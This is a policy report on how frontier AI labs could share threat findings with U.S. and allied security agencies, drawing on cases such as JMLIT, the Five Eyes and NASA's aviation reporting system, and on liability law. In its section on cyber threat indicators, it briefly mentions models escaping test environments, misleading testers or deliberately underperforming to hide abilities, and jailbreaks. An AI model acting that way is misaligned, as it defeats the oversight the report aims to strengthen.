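CISA founded the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative in August 2021 so that companies and agencies could plan for and respond to attacks together. By May 2024, it had 321 partner organisations. A panel of outside advisers, mostly from industry, reviewed it in the CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee's *Optimizing CISA’s Cyber Operational Collaboration Platform* (2024). Interviewees praised its work after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, when companies and agencies exchanged intelligence in near real time. The panel also said it helped substantially in the response to Log4j, a flaw in very widely used software.

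The collaborative did less well between emergencies. CyberScoop's *Panel advises CISA on how to improve industry government collaboration project* describes persistent complaints about lacklustre sharing, falling participation and poor organisation. The panel wanted the collaborative to focus its daily work on actual or potential incidents instead of policy. It also wanted clear rules within 60 days on who could take part, and a list of each member's strengths. The panel relied on briefings and did not measure results, but its criticisms carry some weight because CISA had appointed it.

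In January 2025, CISA (2025) published a playbook telling the collaborative's partners how to share information on AI incidents and what the agency would do with it. Six months later, a contract lapsed and the team went from more than 100 support contractors to ten, according to people who spoke anonymously to Cybersecurity Dive. The contractors had written memos, arranged meetings and handled much of the contact with other federal agencies. Partners could still follow the playbook, but the team had lost many of the people who would have handled their reports.

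The government also suspended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which let companies discuss vulnerabilities with agencies under some legal protection. Montgomery (2026), a retired admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Congress that industry leaders then cancelled meetings and refused to share a cyber working group's findings. His testimony criticizes the administration's cuts throughout, but it cites CISA's own estimate that 40% of posts in key areas were vacant. More than a year after the suspension, the replacement council had not started work.

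The NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which opened in December 2020 to help protect defence contractors and their suppliers, has had a steadier history. The site is unclassified, so company analysts can talk to NSA staff there without a clearance. "We only see part of the picture," its chief said in an NSA account. The agency sees foreign hackers' communications, and companies see what the hackers do on company networks.

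The centre grew from ten partners to more than 100 in its first year, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Celebrates First Anniversary of Cyber Collaboration Center*. Around 2024, its chief said it had over 1,000 partners and reached them through 800 collaboration platforms, MeriTalk reports. That is barely more than one partner per platform, so the centre seems to hold many small conversations at once.

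The centre's best-known success concerns Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers who hid in American infrastructure by using ordinary tools already on its computers. NSA (2024) says that the agency and industry partners identified the group in 2023 and published advice on finding it that May. This is a substantial result, but nearly everything public about the centre's performance comes from the NSA. Since the centre already houses the agency's AI Security Center, labs would join an existing team.

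Under the Industry 100 scheme, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) began in 2017, vetted staff from private firms work at the agency part-time, often for a day a week or less, while their employers keep paying them. In conversation, they can answer questions that the agency might never think to put in a formal request. They also return to their companies knowing what the agency worries about, even if they can't repeat the details. The public case for the scheme rests mainly on the NCSC's own descriptions, so it is hard to tell how much the scheme has achieved. Labs using a similar scheme would have to manage a conflict of interest, because someone on loan from one lab might see a report about a flaw in a rival's model.

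### Britain's money-laundering taskforce

The Joint Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce (JMLIT) has published more about its results than the other arrangements have. The National Crime Agency (NCA), the Home Office, the City of London Police, the banking industry and a few banks developed it and ran a pilot in 2015, according to the NCA's *10 Year Anniversary of the UK's Public Private Partnerships* (2025). No equivalent country had anything comparable at the time.

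Before the Joint Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce (JMLIT) was set up, banks in Britain already had to report suspicious transactions, but a bank filing a report usually didn't know whether the police were interested in that customer. In JMLIT, investigators bring a live case to a small group of vetted bank staff and tell them whom they are looking for. Each bank searches its own records, and together they can trace money that passed through several of them. The taskforce also describes the laundering methods it discovers in alerts to the rest of the industry, leaving out the details of the case.

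By the early 2020s, the NCA credited JMLIT with supporting more than 950 investigations, which had contributed to over 280 arrests and the seizure or freezing of about £86 million. Banks had also identified more than 7,400 suspicious accounts. In 2018, the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that assesses countries' defences against money laundering, praised JMLIT as an example of best practice.

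The totals are less impressive beside the size of the problem. The NCA has estimated that criminals launder more than £100 billion a year through Britain or British companies. JMLIT's £86 million is roughly £13 million a year, or about 0.01% of that. JMLIT is also said only to have "contributed to" the arrests, so it is unclear how many would have happened anyway. A better test would compare JMLIT's cases with similar ones in which the police sent each bank an ordinary request, but the published totals don't make that comparison possible.

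Still, labs could copy the method fairly directly. An agency that suspected a foreign weapons programme of using AI models could describe the pattern to one vetted person at each lab, who would search that lab's accounts. Users' conversations would stay with the lab unless the search found something.

### Fusion centres

After 2001, American states set up regional fusion centres, where police and other agencies combine information about terrorism and crime, often with federal money and staff. In October 2012, a Senate subcommittee published a scathing report on what the centres had produced.

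The subcommittee's staff examined 610 draft intelligence reports that officials at the centres had filed over 13 months in 2009 and 2010. The Department of Homeland Security had cancelled 188 of them, nearly a third, because they contained nothing useful or risked breaking rules that protect Americans' privacy. Of the 386 unclassified reports it published, only 94 had any connection to terrorism, and some of these repeated press releases or news stories. The subcommittee found no report that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped to disrupt an active plot.

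One fusion centre had reported on a Muslim community group's reading list, according to Security Magazine's *Senate Report Investigates Costly DHS Fusion Centers*. The Department of Homeland Security could not determine how much it had spent on the centres, and estimates ranged from less than $300 million to $1.4 billion.

The department called the investigation outdated and inaccurate, and said it ignored what local governments gained from working with federal intelligence officials. Dansky (2012), a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, records that the subcommittee's parent committee also denounced the findings and credited the centres with a significant role in many recent terrorism cases. The centres may well have helped in ways that didn't appear in their reports, for example by giving an FBI agent someone to call. But the subcommittee was judging the reports, and the evidence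 about those is strong. The centres had a duty to report and too little to say about terrorism, so staff filled their reports with irrelevant and sometimes harmful material. The people now proposing a fusion centre for AI would need to avoid creating the same incentive.

### Sharing between allies

The longest-running exchange of secrets in this field is between governments. In March 1946, the United States and Britain agreed to share signals intelligence, which comes from intercepting and decoding communications. Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined over the next decade, and the group became known as the Five Eyes. Under the 1946 agreement, the exchange was to be unrestricted unless one side asked to exclude something and the other agreed, and both promised to keep such exceptions to a minimum. The allies also post liaison officers at each other's headquarters.

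Originator control makes such openness tolerable. If a British agency knows that the NSA will ask before passing a report on, it needs to trust only the NSA, not every department and ally the NSA deals with. When this trust breaks, sharing can stop suddenly. After the *New York Times* published photographs of evidence from the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing, British police stopped sharing information on the attack with American agencies. They resumed within about a day, after receiving new assurances.

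Restrictions can also protect the people named in a report. In 2002, American officials detained Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer, at a New York airport and sent him to Syria, where his jailers tortured him. A Canadian commission of inquiry found that Canadian police had given their investigation files to American agencies without the usual written restrictions. The files wrongly described Arar as an Islamic extremist, and the commission concluded that the Americans had very likely relied on them.

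The same control can keep a warning from the person who needs it. Suppose Australia tells the NSA that a foreign service is recruiting inside an American lab. The NSA can't tell the lab until Australia agrees, and Australia may first have to ask whoever supplied the information. Delays become more likely when analysts combine several sources. If a report draws on intelligence from four allies, and each has an 80% chance of agreeing within a day, the chance that all four do so is 41%. The NSA could remove one ally's contribution, but the warning may not be useful without it.

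Protecting a source can also prevent recipients from checking the source's claims. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Germany's intelligence service passed on claims from an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball but would not let American agencies question him properly. The Pentagon's intelligence agency circulated almost 100 reports based on his claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories. The WMD Commission reported in 2005 that he had made them up. Germany is not one of the Five Eyes, but a lab that received a tear-line report from any agency would have much the same difficulty checking the source's claims as the American analysts did.

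If labs gave agencies findings under originator control, the labs could veto any further sharing, as allied intelligence services can. An agency that learned of a model's new hacking ability might need the lab's permission to warn hospitals. Allied services that refuse such requests usually do so to protect a source, but a lab might refuse because the warning would hurt its sales.

### What the better arrangements had in common

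| Arrangement | Size | Best evidence of results | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance ISAC | Thousands of firms | Members keep paying; shared defence against the attacks from 2012 | Too large for the most sensitive subjects |
| Automated feed | 105 participants in 2024 | A few users called it useful | Little context; dependence on one supplier |
| Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative | 321 partners in 2024 | Ukraine and Log4j | Unclear purpose between crises; lost staff |
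| NSA collaboration centre | Over 1,000 partners | Volt Typhoon | The NSA supplies nearly all the evidence |
| JMLIT | Small vetted group, with wider alerts | Over 280 arrests and £86 million | Tiny share of the problem |
| Fusion centres | Dozens of regional centres | Local contacts, according to supporters | Poor and irrelevant reports |
| Five Eyes | Five states | Has lasted since 1946 | Slow or blocked onward sharing |

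The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative offers the clearest evidence that a concrete shared task helps, because it did well at some times and badly at others with the same organisers and many of the same members. It did well when Russia invaded Ukraine, when everyone knew what they were looking for and why the others needed it. JMLIT deliberately creates the same conditions by starting from a case, whereas the fusion centres' reports had no such starting point.

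Two-way sharing matters because feedback improves what people send. A bank that hears which accounts interested the police can search better next time. The automated feed technically ran both ways, but those who supplied indicators learned little about whether anyone had used them. Energy companies complained of fatigue from the number of indicators they received.

The effect of small size is harder to separate from other advantages. JMLIT's members are also vetted and bring cases, so we can't tell from its results how much its size contributed. The taskforce also looks successful partly because police can count arrests. The NSA has no way to count the attacks that Volt Typhoon never carried out.

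Stable staff may be the easiest of these conditions to lose. The collaborative's contractors left because a contract expired, and a minister suspended the advisory council. The companies had not decided in either case that sharing was a bad idea.

### How labs differ from banks

There are only a handful of frontier labs, so a group of them would be closer in size to the Five Eyes than to FS-ISAC, which serves thousands of banks. Representatives from all the labs could meet in one room and get to know each other well. The group could also skip most of the work of recruiting members, which CISA neglected.

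Labs would find it harder than banks to stay anonymous, though. An anonymous warning from one of several thousand banks reveals almost nothing about its source. If one of six labs anonymously warns the other five that an unreleased model has learned to design a nerve agent, they can probably guess whose model it is. They also learn how advanced a rival's work is, whereas a bank that reports a fraud reveals little about its business. The Justice Department told the inspectors general that some companies feared that sharing threat information could create competitive or antitrust problems. Those fears should be greater in an industry with so few firms.

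Each member also matters more in a group of labs than in a group of banks. If one bank in a thousand leaves, the others will still see most of the same criminals, but nobody else can test a departing lab's unreleased models or search its users' conversations, so the group loses that information. The automated feed suffered a similar loss when a single agency's departure removed most of its volume.

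Banks also get far more practice than labs, because they face fraud every day and soon learn whether a warning system works. A lab may discover a dangerous new AI capability once a year or less, and the people who receive its report may have changed jobs since the last one. Exercises can partly make up for this. The collaborative's advisers suggested holding at least two a year to test whether it could find the right partners for a given problem.

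The other large difference is that a bank mostly sees attacks on itself and its customers, while a lab can see someone preparing to attack an unrelated organisation. In autumn 2025, Anthropic detected through its monitoring that hackers, whom it linked to the Chinese state, were using Claude against about 30 organisations around the world. None of the other labs could have protected those targets. A group of only labs and security agencies would still need a way to reach the companies under attack. The quickest route to many of them is probably their industry's ISAC.

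## What protects a firm that reports?

A lab that tells an agency about a danger also creates a record that other people could use against it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or losing ground to competitors. A lab could face:

- lawsuits from users whose conversations it hands over, or from victims who use its report as proof that it knew of a danger
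- penalties, if a regulator treats the report as a confession
- public records requests, through which a journalist or a rival could get a copy
- antitrust claims, if it discusses its models with other labs
- the loss of trade secrets that the report describes
- retaliation from a government that is also a customer

The main protection in the United States is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It partly addresses most of these risks, but only for information about cyber threats.

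### The 2015 Act

Under the Act, a company may share a *cyber threat indicator* or a *defensive measure* (a way of detecting or stopping an attack) with the government or another company. The U.S. Code allows this "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so a privacy statute, for example, can't forbid it. The company must be trying to protect computer systems or the information on them, and it must remove personal information unrelated to the threat.

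Courts must promptly dismiss any lawsuit over sharing that follows these rules. The protection covers only the sharing, so if a lab's model broke into a hospital's network, the hospital couldn't sue the lab for telling the government about it, but could still sue over the break-in.

The Act also protects the information once the government has it. Under the U.S. Code, officials must withhold it from public records requests, and the company keeps its trade secret rights. No federal, state or local government may use it to regulate the company's lawful activities, although cybersecurity regulators may draw on it when they write rules. Because this protection covers only lawful activities, a company that broke the law is still exposed. It is unclear whether an export control order, like the one that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, would count as regulation under the Act.

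Federal agencies may use the information a firm reports only for certain purposes, including cybersecurity, preventing a specific threat of death or serious injury, and prosecuting espionage or the theft of trade secrets.

To be protected from lawsuits, a company that sends an indicator to the government electronically generally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's system. The exceptions are follow-up discussions of an indicator the company has already shared, and a regulated company's messages to its own regulator. A lab that emailed a new finding straight to CAISI or the NSA might therefore lose this protection. The President can add another receiving agency after giving Congress 30 days' notice, but the Act excludes the Pentagon and the NSA. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, would be eligible.

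### Repeated lapses

Congress passed the Act with a ten-year term, which ended on September 30, 2025. The Act has since lapsed twice, from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and from January 31 to February 3, 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), which cites official guidance. The February renewal was retroactive to the original expiry date, as *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* explains. Companies that had shared information during the gaps could therefore claim protection later, but they couldn't have counted on it when they shared.

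The Act's current extension expires on December 11, 2026. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House's annual defence bill would renew the Act for ten years but the Senate's version would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has refused to allow a long renewal unless Congress also bars officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. His complaint is partly about the cyber defence agency CISA, which has the same initials as the Act. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that the committee's senior Democrat, Gary Peters, has accused Paul of conflating the Act with the agency.

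The lapses may have done less harm than companies feared. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing. But *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (Alger, 2026) quotes an executive at a security company who said some organisations had stopped sharing entirely until the protections returned. Neither gave figures, and both could be right about different companies. The alliance's members already had agreements and were used to sharing. Daniel thought the uncertainty might have discouraged newcomers, and labs setting up an exchange with security agencies would mostly be newcomers.

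### Does an AI finding count as a cyber threat indicator?

The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the Act does not specifically address AI. Whether it protects a lab's finding therefore depends on general definitions that Congress wrote for attacks on computers.

Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), a cyber threat indicator is information necessary to describe or identify such things as a security vulnerability, a method of defeating a security control, the harm caused by an incident, or any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat. A *cybersecurity threat* is an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security of a system or its data. An action that only breaks a consumer service's terms is not a cybersecurity threat.

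Applied to the findings that labs are likely to have, the definitions suggest these answers, though courts have yet to test them:

| Finding | Cyber threat indicator? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A model finds a flaw in widely used software | Yes | The flaw is a security vulnerability |
| Hackers steal a model's weights | Yes | The theft is an attack on the lab's systems |
| A model under test breaks into an outside system | Probably | The definition of a threat doesn't require a human attacker |
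| A model scores highly on hacking tests | Doubtful | A score describes an ability, with no particular attack or flaw |
| A user finds a jailbreak | Depends on the safeguard | A security control must protect a system or its data |
| A rival copies a model by distillation | Doubtful | The rival may only be breaking the terms of service |
| A model misleads its testers | Usually no | Deception alone doesn't threaten a computer system |
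| A model helps a novice make a pathogen | No | The danger is to people, with no attack on a computer |

A jailbreak that gets a model to reveal another customer's data defeats a security control, but one that gets it to explain how to make a nerve agent may not, because the safeguard it bypasses protects people outside the system. The lab would then have less protection for reporting the second jailbreak, even though it could easily be more dangerous.

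A model's misbehaviour raises a similar problem. If a model escapes from its test environment, the lab can probably share how it got out, since the environment's barriers are security controls. If the model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do, an agency would want to know, but no computer system is under attack.

Labs could make a hacking result fit the definition better by sharing the methods the model used along with its score, but those methods are also what an attacker would most want to steal.

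Daniel thinks he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI companies need, but he would still like Congress to update them, for example to mention distillation attacks. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists better sharing of threat information among its 16 policy options, after several of the experts it consulted named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge. According to Bureaucracy Times, GAO also reported experts' concern that uncertainty about liability makes companies reluctant to share information about AI tools. Adding AI to the definitions would remove some of that uncertainty, but information about dangerous biological abilities would need separate protection because it falls outside the Act's purpose.

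### What rival labs may discuss

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and companies harmed by an illegal agreement can sue for three times their losses. The 2015 Act lets companies exchange cyber threat indicators and help each other prevent or investigate attacks without breaking antitrust law. It does not let them fix prices, divide a market, organise a boycott, or exchange customer lists or plans for future competition.

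If OpenAI told Anthropic how hackers had got round the protections on its network, the exemption would almost certainly apply. If both companies then agreed to delay their next models until they had fixed the weakness, their claim to the exemption would be much weaker. They could argue that the delay helped to prevent an attack, but customers might argue that two competitors had agreed to hold back their products. Even a shared list of suspicious accounts could create legal problems if it looked like a customer list.

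The Act does not exempt discussions of biological or chemical dangers. Such discussions aren't automatically illegal, and a court would usually weigh their purpose and effect on competition, but the lab's lawyers would have no clear rule to rely on. The Frontier Model Forum has built legal and technical arrangements for antitrust compliance into its exchange, which probably explains some of its narrow limits on what members can share.

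Labs could reduce the antitrust risk by asking the Justice Department for a *business review letter*, in which the department states whether it would currently challenge a plan. The letter wouldn't stop a private company from suing. Labs can also avoid agreeing on a response, as long as each lab that receives the warning really does decide on its own whether to delay its model.

### Protected critical infrastructure information

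An older law, the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, protects some information that the 2015 Act may not. A company voluntarily submits the information to the Department of Homeland Security and asks for protection. If the information qualifies, the government must keep it out of public records releases. If the company submitted it in good faith, nobody may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent. An official who knowingly discloses it without authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year.

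This law doesn't expire, which makes it a more dependable protection than the 2015 Act. It protects the submission but not the underlying facts, which a regulator or victim can still use if they get them another way.

The U.S. Code defines critical infrastructure information as non-public information related to the security of critical infrastructure, including assessments of its vulnerability. The results of a test in which a model took control of a copy of a water company's pumps could well qualify. An attack plan a lab found in a user's conversation might too, if the target was a power station. A general finding that a model could help make a pathogen would probably not qualify, even though an outbreak could close hospitals.

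### Why pilots report to NASA

In aviation, people have reported their own mistakes to the government for 50 years. The reporting system grew out of a crash that an earlier warning might have prevented. On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when it was safe to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for telling TWA's.

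The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975 and promised limited immunity to those who used it. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA to receive the reports, because NASA had aviation expertise but no power to punish pilots. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

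A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends NASA a description of what happened, with their name and contact details on a separate strip. NASA's analysts read the report and may call the person with questions. They then stamp the strip and return it as proof of filing, without keeping a copy. The analysts remove the names of people and companies and make dates and other revealing details less precise before adding the report to a public database. If a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA can alert the FAA or others who can fix it.

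FAA rules forbid the agency from using these reports to punish anyone, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. The person who reports also gets some protection if the FAA learns of the violation elsewhere. The FAA can still record the violation, but it won't impose a fine or suspend a licence if the person meets these conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
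- The FAA has not found the person responsible for another violation in the past five years.
- The person sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.

NASA does not remove names from reports of accidents or crimes, and passes those reports to the responsible authorities.

The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million in total. This shows that many people trust it, but the number of reports doesn't measure how often each kind of mistake happens. Reporting is voluntary, and a pilot who thinks a controller noticed an error has more reason to report it than one who thinks nobody did. NASA warns users not to use the database to infer how common a problem is.

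Voluntary reports are better for discovering a hazard than for measuring it, so an agency that received them from labs would need another way to tell whether AI incidents were becoming more common. NASA tried to solve this problem in aviation with a telephone survey of about 24,000 pilots, which ended in 2004. In 2007, it refused to release the results to the Associated Press, partly because they might damage public confidence in airlines. It published some of the data after members of Congress objected. A National Academies committee later found such serious weaknesses in the survey that it advised against using the data to calculate incident rates.

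Labs could not easily copy NASA's methods directly. Removing a pilot's name hides them among hundreds of thousands of others, but removing a lab's name would hide it less well because there are so few labs. Aviation's immunity also protects individuals' licences, whereas a lab's report could affect its whole business.

Separating the agency that receives reports from the regulator would be easier to copy. NASA, which receives the reports in aviation, doesn't answer to the transport officials who regulate pilots. CAISI is not itself a regulator, but its parent, the Commerce Department, imposed the export controls on Fable 5. A lab might reasonably worry that a finding it gave CAISI would reach the officials who could stop it from selling its model.

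### When the government is also a customer

None of these laws prevents the government from taking its business away from a company that displeases it. In early 2026, Anthropic was supplying Claude to the Pentagon, which wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. At the end of February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon moved to designate it a "supply-chain risk", a label intended for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage government systems.

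Anthropic sued, and in March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the President's instruction and the designation. She found that the government had probably punished the company unlawfully for criticising it in public. In April, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation the Pentagon had made under a different law. At that point, Anthropic was still shut out of Pentagon contracts, but other agencies could use its models. Both rulings were provisional, so they didn't settle how far the government can use contracts against a lab.

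The dispute was over contract terms, not a safety finding that Anthropic had brought to the Pentagon. But any lab with government contracts now knows how quickly a disagreement can put those contracts at risk. The pressure evidently did not stop Anthropic from reporting findings to the government later that year. A smaller lab with fewer other customers might be more cautious about reporting.

Section 3(b) of NSPM-11 applies this kind of pressure to companies generally. It directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, and it also covers those companies' work as subcontractors. The policies require the AI systems that national security agencies adopt to be reliable and controllable, so a lab that honestly reported several cases of a model escaping control could supply evidence against itself. The memorandum does not protect a company's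 own reports.

The exceptions for threat intelligence sharing and testing let an agency keep talking to a company that has lost its other contracts. The agency's head must report each exception in writing to two of the President's assistants within 30 days. But the agency decides whether to grant an exception, so the company can't count on one when deciding whether to report.

The 2015 Act helps a little here. The U.S. Code specifies that nothing in the Act allows agencies to make a contract conditional on a company's sharing indicators, but the Act doesn't stop them from ending a contract for another reason.

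### Does immunity shelter negligence?

Protecting companies that report can also protect companies that were careless. Suppose better isolation for a lab's tests would cost $2 million and remove a 10% chance of a break-in that would cost other organisations $50 million. The expected harm is $5 million, so the lab should spend the money. Having to compensate the victims would give it a financial reason to spend it, but most of that reason would disappear if the lab could escape all liability by reporting the break-in afterwards.

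The 2015 Act largely avoids this problem by protecting the report but leaving the lab liable for the break-in. Secrecy can still make it harder for victims to recover their losses, since they may never learn which model attacked them. A lab with a duty to report to an agency would also need a duty to tell the organisations its model had harmed.

Protection for companies that report has gone wrong in aviation. Under a separate FAA programme for companies, an airline can avoid a fine by disclosing its own violation. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had flown 46 aircraft without required inspections for fuselage cracks. The programme required the airline to stop the violation immediately, but it flew the same aircraft on 1,451 more flights before completing the inspections. An FAA supervisor knew the uninspected aircraft were still flying but accepted the disclosure and did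 not ground them. Two FAA inspectors took the case to Congress, and Southwest eventually agreed to pay $7.5 million.

Defenders of immunity can fairly reply that Southwest broke the programme's conditions and that the FAA failed to enforce them. The programme protects an airline only if it reports an inadvertent violation before the FAA learns of it, stops the violation at once and agrees to a lasting fix that the FAA can check. Without some protection, Southwest might not have reported the missed inspections.

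A rule for labs could use similar conditions. A lab might avoid a penalty for a break-in by its model if it reported promptly, preserved its logs, warned the victims and fixed the test environment by an agreed date. It would lose this protection if it had ignored an earlier warning about the same weakness or misled the agency. The lab would still have to compensate anyone it had harmed.

The duty to repair matters because collecting reports can give a false impression that somebody is dealing with the danger. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found that records from about the previous three years contained more than 15,000 cases of helicopters and airliners coming close to each other near the airport. An agency that protects a lab in return for a repair needs to check that the lab has made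 it, and to withdraw the protection if it hasn't.

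## Who checks a secret channel, and who is left out of it?

An agency can check whether a lab has repaired a weakness, but somebody also has to oversee the agency. The NSA, for example, may want the weakness left open because it breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones.

### Flaws an agency would rather keep

The US government settles this conflict through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. An agency that learns of a software flaw unknown to the public submits it to the Equities Review Board, which decides whether to tell the software's maker. The board's ten members are the departments of State, Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Commerce and Defense, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the White House budget office. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, runs the board's secretariat. According to *White House Releases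 New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws*, agencies with an interest in a flaw have five business days to state their position, and companies have no seat on the board.

The board weighs the harm attackers could do with the flaw against what the government could gain by using it, and considers the effects on companies and foreign relations. The default is to disclose the flaw unless an agency can show an overriding interest in keeping it secret, and each year the board reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret. But there are exceptions for sensitive operations and for agreements with outside partners. In 2016, the FBI paid a contractor to unlock the iPhone of a San Bernardino attacker, then said it couldn't submit the method for review because it hadn't bought the technical details.

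The public could not read the current rules until after a disastrous theft from the NSA. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the agency's hacking tools and began releasing them in 2016. One tool, EternalBlue, exploited a Windows flaw that the NSA had reportedly used for more than five years. The agency reportedly warned Microsoft once it learned of the theft, and Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, a month before the group published the tool.

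That May, attackers used EternalBlue in WannaCry, malicious software that spread by itself, encrypted people's files and demanded payment. The American and British governments later linked the attackers to North Korea. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. British auditors estimated that hospitals in England cancelled about 19,000 appointments.

When the White House published the board's charter in November 2017, it said that accountability was important for public confidence in the process. Dark Reading (2017) described the release as a response to demands for openness that had grown since the Shadow Brokers' leak.

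Earlier disclosure would not have protected everyone from WannaCry, since many victims had not installed a patch released two months earlier. But keeping a flaw secret is also a bet that nobody else will find it. A 2017 RAND study estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of a stock of secret flaws within a year. Another study that year, by Herr, Schneier and Morris, put the yearly rate of rediscovery at 15% to 20%. At these rates, the chance that someone else finds a given flaw within five years is about 25% to 67%. Both estimates predate AI models that can search software for flaws, and such models should make rediscovery more likely.

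Outsiders can't judge how well the board decides which flaws to disclose and which to keep. Its first public count showed that the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, but not how many it kept.

### An equities process for model capabilities

The board could probably handle some findings about AI without much change, because they are much like ordinary software flaws. Suppose a lab discovers a phrase that makes a freely available model ignore its instructions, and both a foreign army and American hospitals use that model. An agency might want to keep the phrase secret so it can use it against the army, while the hospitals need the model fixed.

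A report that an unreleased model can break into well-defended networks is harder to handle. The lab already knows about the ability, and there may be nothing to patch. A board for model capabilities would instead have to decide:

- which other labs and network operators to warn, and how much to tell them
- whether to ask the lab to delay the model or keep the finding quiet
- whether agencies may use the ability while other people are still unprepared for it
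- when the secrecy should end

The board would also need different members. The current board doesn't include the health department, which would have to prepare for a model that helped people make pathogens. The NSA should have a vote because it understands the attackers, but it is a poor choice to run the board's paperwork and schedule because it may want to use a capability itself. A yearly review would also be too slow if rival labs could reach the same ability within months.

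### The case for a secret benchmark

The NSA has more power over covered frontier models than over software flaws. It sets the threshold with the Treasury and CISA, but its director makes the final decision on whether a model crosses it. There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticises the arrangement but accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. A developer that had seen the questions could also train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, which would make its score meaningless. Some questions may involve real flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

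These reasons apply less well to the threshold, and hardly at all to the rules for taking part. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published descriptions of the abilities that would trigger extra safeguards, but not all their tests. The government could likewise describe in a sentence or two what a covered model can do. Without that description, a lab planning a new model may have to guess how close the model is to the threshold.

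### The decision not to publish the framework

On August 3, 2026, a White House official said that the framework for early access was complete but would not describe it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the June order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. The official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

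The next day, the White House went through the framework with selected companies, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that there was no plan to publish it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) nevertheless described some of its contents. The framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. The government would keep the models in high-security environments and log who used them. These rules seem unlikely to help an attacker.

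OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. They asked the government not to interfere with A/B testing (comparing versions of a model) during development, and the White House agreed, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Accounts of who attended the August meeting differ. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists several large companies and "a variety of smaller companies". But *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites reporting that the White House generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the talks. A few small firms may have heard the result at the meeting without having helped to shape it.

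The framework excludes open models, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that some people expect companies that make open models to benefit from facing fewer obstacles, while others fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued on September 1 to obtain the framework. Its main argument is that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress or outside experts (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government handed over 132 pages that month, but they revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

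On October 30, the government withheld all 30 remaining records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list the government gave the group. The government withheld the seven-page framework partly under the exemption for classified information, although the official's remark in August had implied that it was unclassified. An agency can classify a document after someone requests it, but only if a senior official takes part in the decision.

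The government also cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to withhold its own rules, although Congress wrote the Act's secrecy provisions to protect information that companies send to the government. By early November, no court appeared to have ruled on whether the Act allows this.

The government had a better case for withholding 28 of the records, which identified to labs the trusted partners that could have early access to a model. It argued that the names came from confidential customer lists. A list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking model would also help anyone who wanted to steal the model.

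### Errors that outsiders can't correct

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process can catch the NSA's mistakes, because the agency's director helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it.

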